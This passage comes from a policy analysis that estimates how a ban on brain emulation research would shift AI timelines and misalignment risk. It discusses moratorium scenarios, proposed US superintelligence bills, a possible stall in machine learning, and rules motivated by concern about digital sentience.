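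A restriction that began today would deprive such a project of years of preparation. The memo's figures can be used to estimate the loss, though its author used them to judge whether funding emulation is worthwhile. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that the world would then agree to a moratorium on AI, for a combined 1%. If both conditions held, it estimates that having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points.

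If AGI is five years away, everything the emulation field does before then would save such a project only about a month, because AI could redo most of the work quickly. That month matters only if the moratorium collapses during it. Suppose the moratorium has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month and emulation takes *T* months to build. The chance that the moratorium survives for *T* months and collapses in the next one is about *h* × e^(−*hT*). This chance is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, and for a 12-month project that maximum is about 3%.

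Multiplying 1% by 3% and by 10 points gives 0.003 points, about the same as the 13 hours. The memo uses a third of the maximum as a more realistic estimate, which would give 0.001 points.

If the restriction on emulation stayed in force after AGI, the loss could be up to 0.1 points, since the world would lose the option altogether. But governments that had agreed to stop AI and wanted emulations instead would presumably repeal the restriction. An expiry date, or a simple way to lift the restriction in an emergency, would avoid nearly all of this loss.

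### Displaced researchers who join AI safety

Some displaced people would work on AI safety, and very few of them would be needed to make up for 13 lost hours. In Bostrom's formula, the risk and the rate of safety progress affect the value of lost time and extra work in the same way, so they cancel. The people who move into safety would only need to add as much work before AGI arrives as the field does in 13 hours.

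Suppose AI safety has 1,000 full-time researchers. In 13 hours of calendar time, or 0.00148 of a year, they do about 1.5 person-years of work. One extra safety researcher working for 18 months would therefore make up for the 40 people who joined AI companies. This is because AI research is a much larger field than AI safety research, so each additional person changes it less.

The true number is probably higher. If newcomers were a quarter as productive as the average safety researcher, and people accounted for only a third of safety progress, with the rest coming from computing power and better models, the number would be 18 person-years. Four people could do that work in four and a half years. Making up for the lost alternative as well would take about 6 person-years on the favourable assumptions and 75 on the unfavourable ones.

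A moratorium would displace 100 to 500 people. If an extra 2% of them joined AI safety, that would be two to ten people, or 10 to 50 person-years over five years. This would probably offset the harm from the 13 hours and might offset some or all of the harm from losing emulation. Modellers have some relevant experience, since working out what a network of neurons computes is a lot like working out what an artificial network computes.

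Not all of that work would reduce risk, because safety research can also make AI more capable, as Benson-Tilsen warned. A neuroscientist who helps a company understand its model may also help improve it. A moratorium could also stop some of the brain mapping that Byrnes expects to help alignment, and a few people moving into safety research might not make up for that loss.

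## When would the effect be large?

A moratorium on emulation would probably bring advanced AI forward by hours. Bringing it forward by a month would take about 6% more AI research, because a field that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2^(1/12), or 1.06, in a month. On spending of $150 billion a year, that is roughly $9 billion more. Dedicated emulation research receives at most $100 million a year, so it couldn't supply that much even if all of its funding moved to AI.

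In practice, only part of the money would move. The table shows how large the emulation field would have to be if 15% (the central share) or 55% (the high share) of its money were diverted.

| Advanced AI arrives sooner by | Extra AI research needed | Extra money a year | Emulation budget if 15% moves | Emulation budget if 55% moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.2% | $0.3 billion | $1.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
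| One week | 1.3% | $2 billion | $13 billion | $3.6 billion |
| One month | 6% | $9 billion | $59 billion | $16 billion |
| One year | 100% | $150 billion | $1 trillion | $270 billion |

At the central share, a one-month shift would require an emulation field with about twice the funding of all neuroscience, which receives around $30 billion a year. In any year that AI research doubles, the required budget doubles too. If AI research grew by only 30% a year, an extra $3.3 billion would be enough for a one-month shift.

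The spending threshold is lower if the money goes to researchers. With the growth rates and labour weight used earlier, speeding up AI by a month would take 27% more researchers, or about 2,700 in a workforce of 10,000. If 15% of displaced people moved into AI, a moratorium would have to displace 18,000 of them, at least 36 times as many as now work on emulation. At $200,000 each, they would cost $3.6 billion a year, far below the $59 billion threshold. Restricting an emulation field that employed thousands of modellers would therefore speed up AI more than restricting one that spent the same money on microscopes.

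### If governments halt de novo AI

A ban on emulation would matter most if governments had already stopped AI from becoming more advanced. Bradley and Saad tell a story set in such a world, where governments ban models larger than GPT-7. Companies keep improving the permitted models and finding new uses for them. The models become indispensable but never reach AGI, so people still do the most important scientific research. By 2080, a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and has the scans it needs to try emulating a human.

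If governments then banned emulation too, OpenMind's staff could not legally help anyone build a larger model. They could still make the permitted models more efficient, which might cause a bigger jump in AI capabilities when the ban on larger models ended. But the main harm would be losing emulation just when it was most likely to come first.

Suppose emulation had a 50% chance of arriving before the AI ban collapsed, and a rule against it halved that chance. If having emulation first lowers misalignment risk by one percentage point, the average estimated earlier, the rule raises that risk by 0.25 points. If the reduction is six points, as in the most favourable case, the rule raises the risk by 1.5 points. These increases are 25 and 150 times the central estimate for a rule adopted today.

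The memo that estimated what AI gains from neuroscience gives a much smaller estimate for the benefit of funding emulation for use under a moratorium. As described earlier, it starts from a 1% chance (10% of 10%) that emulations would be useful and the world would agree to a moratorium, in which case having them in time would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. It estimates that an extra $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by about nine days, with a 0.3% chance that those days determine whether it arrives in time. Multiplying 1% by 0.3% and by 10 points gives a risk reduction of 0.0003 percentage points.

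By the same method, $10 million buys 0.00015 points and $1 billion buys 0.0005, so spending a hundred times as much brings only about three times the benefit. The field is too small to absorb a billion dollars quickly, and AGI could soon redo most of the work it paid for.

That last assumption explains much of the difference between the two results. In the memo, the moratorium begins after AGI exists, and AI can then help build an emulation in about a year. In Bradley and Saad's story, the moratorium begins before AGI, so emulation takes decades and nothing makes the earlier work obsolete. A rule against emulation would therefore do much more harm during a long moratorium that began before AGI than during one that began afterwards.

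Whether emulation is legal might also affect how long the halt in AI development lasted. OpenMind's employees hope that emulations will end the need for paid work and develop treatments that greatly extend people's lives. Other people want AGI for the same reasons. Outlawing emulation would give them more reason to press for AGI, because they would lose a way to pursue those goals without breaking the AI ban.

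Banning emulation could also make the halt more stable. If emulation were allowed, a government might suspect that a rival's emulation laboratory was hiding an AI project, and partial emulations could give AI developers ideas to use as soon as the halt ended. The pressure to break the halt would probably matter more in the later decades, when emulation was close enough for people to count on it.

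Even a slight effect on the halt's stability would outweigh everything else in the substitution argument. If a halt has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it lasts ten years on average. If banning emulation raised that chance to 11%, the average would fall to about nine years and one month. If each hour is worth the same, losing those 11 months is about 600 times as bad as losing 13 hours.

A worldwide halt that begins before AGI and lasts for decades looks unlikely, perhaps a 5% chance. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) mentions calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the main American proposal "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted tighter oversight even though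 several heads of AI companies want it. A national law would not be enough anyway, so the sign to watch for is an agreement between the United States and China that lets each inspect the other's data centres.

### Would a ban on superintelligence cover emulations?

A proposal introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States. Whether it would ban a human emulation depends on small differences in wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A faithful human emulation matches human performance by design. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan,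 2026) instead defines superintelligence as a system that beats human performance in most domains. An unmodified emulation would not meet that definition, though a faster or edited one might.

Either way, the emulation would also have to count as an "artificial intelligence system". Its owners could argue that nobody designed its intelligence, because they copied it from a brain. The summary does not mention emulation.

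The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which Stan describes as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new federal department had enough staff and clear rules. An emulation gets most of its abilities from a brain scan, so its developers might do little training. But an averaged emulation like Emma needs the equivalent of several million years of processing before it can think clearly. At the memo's lowest estimate for running an emulation, 3 × 10^17 operations a second, one million years takes about 10^31 operations. If regulators counted that processing as training, even one million years of it would exceed the limit by a factor of about a million.

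The provision most likely to apply to a human emulation lists six "precursor" traits. Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. An emulated AI researcher could do AI research, and a company could make many copies. Reckless violations would also be crimes, so a company couldn't safely assume that its emulation was harmless.

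The bill would still let people emulate a fly and probably a mouse, so most of today's research would remain legal and only its final product would be threatened. A second bill, which Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The first few human emulations would need about 20,000 chips each. Existing centres have more than enough chips for those, but would struggle to run large numbers of emulations.

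Casar also wants a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and thinks it might win Republican support. If so, it has a better chance of passing than the full ban. The skinny bill would probably not restrict emulation until emulations could do AI research themselves.

### Would limits on AI push effort into emulation?

Substitution could be far stronger in the opposite direction, from other AI to emulation, because AI research is a much larger field. Moving 1% of its funding into emulation would supply about $1.5 billion a year, 15 to 150 times what emulation receives now. Over 20 years that would total $30 billion, which is within Schons's range for the cost of a first human emulation.

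The 1% is only an illustration, and the true share might be lower. Scientists who must change topics usually choose the nearest permitted one, and for most AI researchers that would be smaller models or new uses for existing ones. Bradley and Saad's AI developers do this after the ban. Brain-inspired AI would be another close substitute, especially if the law limited training operations, because a start-up such as Flourish, which wants to build more efficient AI, might stay under the limit.

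Investors would also have less reason to fund human emulation if a law banned any system that matched human abilities, because an emulation would then be as hard to sell as an AGI. Bradley and Saad's fictional ban permits emulation research because the research involves nothing more advanced than GPT-7 on the benchmarks regulators use. But Emma eventually scores high enough to trigger extra safety requirements.

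The emulation field also couldn't spend the money well at first. According to the memo, hiring, training and setting up new laboratories would take years, and there would be almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. A short pause on AI would therefore do little for emulation, but a 20-year pause could transform the field.

If governments did impose a long pause on AI, emulation funding would very likely at least double, since doubling it would take less than 0.1% of AI research spending. An early sign would be fundraising by emulation start-ups that present themselves as a legal alternative to AGI. People who oppose emulation out of concern about suffering may therefore help increase funding for it if they support an AI pause that leaves emulation out.

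### If machine learning stalls

A restriction could also have a large effect if current AI methods stopped improving and the missing idea came from studying the brain. The restriction would then delay AGI. If neuroscience would find the idea in ten years at its current rate, a moratorium that removed 3.5% of the relevant work, the figure used earlier, would lengthen the search by about four months.

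The delay would be longer if emulation research were more likely than other neuroscience to find the idea. If it were five times as useful per dollar, the search would take two years longer. Emulation research might have such an advantage because an emulation that can learn needs the rules by which neurons change, and a missing idea about learning could well be among them. Neuroscientists used only about a hundred recordings to work out the classic rule for how the timing of signals strengthens a connection between neurons. According to the memo, nobody has tried to learn the full set of rules for even one of the brain's hundreds of neuron types.

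The memo estimates that a million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rules, but even 100 million might not be if the rules depend heavily on context. An emulation programme of ordinary size could therefore find something valuable, so its budget is a poor guide to how much AI developers would lose from a ban.

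A stall would also increase the ordinary substitution effect. If AI research effort grew by only 3% a year, the people diverted by a moratorium would advance AI research by about 17 days instead of 13 hours. Four months of delay would still outweigh that. AI companies in a stalled field would also probably hire fewer people.

There is little sign of a stall now, since METR found that Anthropic's progress has recently doubled in speed. There might be a 5–10% chance of a stall lasting ten years or more before AGI. If the brain held the missing idea in a quarter of those cases, the chance of both would be about 2%.

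The first sign would be several generations of larger models that hardly improved on the ones before, though that alone wouldn't show that brain research could do better. Stronger evidence would be a method taken from the brain that beat the best existing models with the same computing power. Flourish is trying to build something like this, so its first results will be informative.

### If emulation grows to billions of dollars a year

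A long moratorium would block the field's future growth as well as its current work. If emulation research now receives $50 million a year and would otherwise grow by 20% annually, it would reach about $4 billion a year after 24 years, roughly when Metzinger's proposed ban would end. Total spending over that time would be more than $20 billion, compared with $1.2 billion if annual funding stayed flat.

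AI could make this growth more likely by running laboratories, because measuring how neurons change is repetitive work. One automated system costing $1–5 million can maintain 38,000 small wells of living cells, and robots can treat, preserve and photograph the cells. The memo's largest plausible programme, which would make 100 million measurements in a year, would need about 500 such systems and 6,000 microscopes.

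AI-run laboratories would employ few people, so a ban would mostly free up money. The table shows how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if 15% of that money moved into AI research, again assuming that AI research costs $150 billion a year.

| Emulation budget | AI research doubles yearly | AI research grows 30% a year | AI research grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 hour | 3 hours | 9 hours |
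| $1 billion | 13 hours | 33 hours | 4 days |
| $10 billion | 5 days | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |

Redirecting even a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by a month only if AI research had almost stopped growing. These figures also overstate the effect, because AI companies have no use for thousands of microscopes and AI research will probably cost more than $150 billion by the time emulation costs $10 billion.

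Computing power would matter more once human emulations existed. A hundred of them would use about 2 million H100-equivalents and cost $35 billion a year to run. The leading AI labs have about 9 million H100-equivalents for research. If a ban freed the emulations' chips and half went to these labs, AI would arrive nearly four weeks sooner. But the world would lose far more than four weeks from a ban imposed when a hundred human emulations were already running.

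In the years before that, the larger harm would again be the loss of emulation as an alternative to other forms of AI. If spending billions of dollars a year raised emulation's chance of coming first from 2% to 10%, and a ban eliminated that chance, misalignment risk would rise by 0.1 percentage points on average, ten times the earlier central estimate.

Such growth has perhaps a 5% chance of happening before AGI. The memo assumes that the whole field will spend only $600 million if AGI is ten years away and $3 billion if it is 20 years away. Bradley and Saad list Australia, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States among the governments that have paid for large brain projects, but none of these has spent billions a year on emulation.

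Orders for microscopes would give plenty of warning. Scanning a human brain in a year would take 16,000 of them, with parts costing $0.8–1.6 billion in total. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year.

### If the rule is too broad

A badly drafted rule could have a larger effect than a ban on emulation alone, because it would displace more people. If the rule stopped all connectomics and brain simulation, 100 to 500 people might move into AI, which would bring advanced AI forward by 30 hours to six days. If it stopped all neuroscience concerned with how brains compute and 10% of those researchers moved, AI companies would gain 1,000 to 4,000 people. Advanced AI would then arrive 12 days to six weeks sooner if the newcomers were as productive as existing staff, which is doubtful for so large a group.

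However, AI developers would lose everything that this research would have taught them. If the research accounts for 3% of AI progress and advanced AI is five years away, losing it would delay advanced AI by nearly two months, which outweighs even the six weeks. If advanced AI is only two years away, the delay would be about three weeks, so advanced AI might still arrive slightly sooner.

A rule that covered brain-inspired AI would add very little to mainstream machine learning. Flourish's $500 million already pays for AI research, so moving it to another kind of AI would not make the field larger. AI would probably advance a little more slowly, because fewer people would be trying alternatives to the mainstream approach.

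Lawmakers worried about sentience would have some reason to restrict related technologies too. Bradley and Saad point out that less detailed emulations could arrive before precise ones, as could organoids (small clumps of brain cells grown in a laboratory) and neuromorphic computers, whose chips work somewhat like neurons. They mention an Australian neuromorphic machine on the scale of a human brain that was due to start in 2024. A law against simulating large networks of neurons could ban such a machine even if its owners only wanted to save electricity.

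A rule against any system that might be sentient could also cover ordinary machine learning. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 20% chance that somebody would create a digital mind by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050, so demands for a general rule could come soon. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay both emulations and advanced AI systems that may deserve moral consideration until they solve the ethical problems.

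Such a rule would amount to a pause on AI, so people displaced from emulation could not speed up other AI work, which would also be forbidden. Under the earlier central assumptions, a year's pause would lower misalignment risk by 2.1 percentage points, about 200 times the harm from losing emulation as an alternative. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents cited indirect benefits for AI safety as a reason to support a moratorium on digital minds. Others thought a moratorium would delay safety measures, or that people would end up creating digital minds later, when more was at stake.

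A ban on connectomics has well under a 1% chance of passing, since too much medical research depends on the same methods. A sentience rule strict enough to stop leading AI companies is a little more likely, perhaps 2–3% before AGI, but still unlikely because it would threaten an enormous industry. The best early sign of whether a law would also restrict machine learning would be the definitions in its first draft. A ban on copying brains would not cover machine learning, but a ban on creating systems that might suffer could cover both machine learning and brain emulation.
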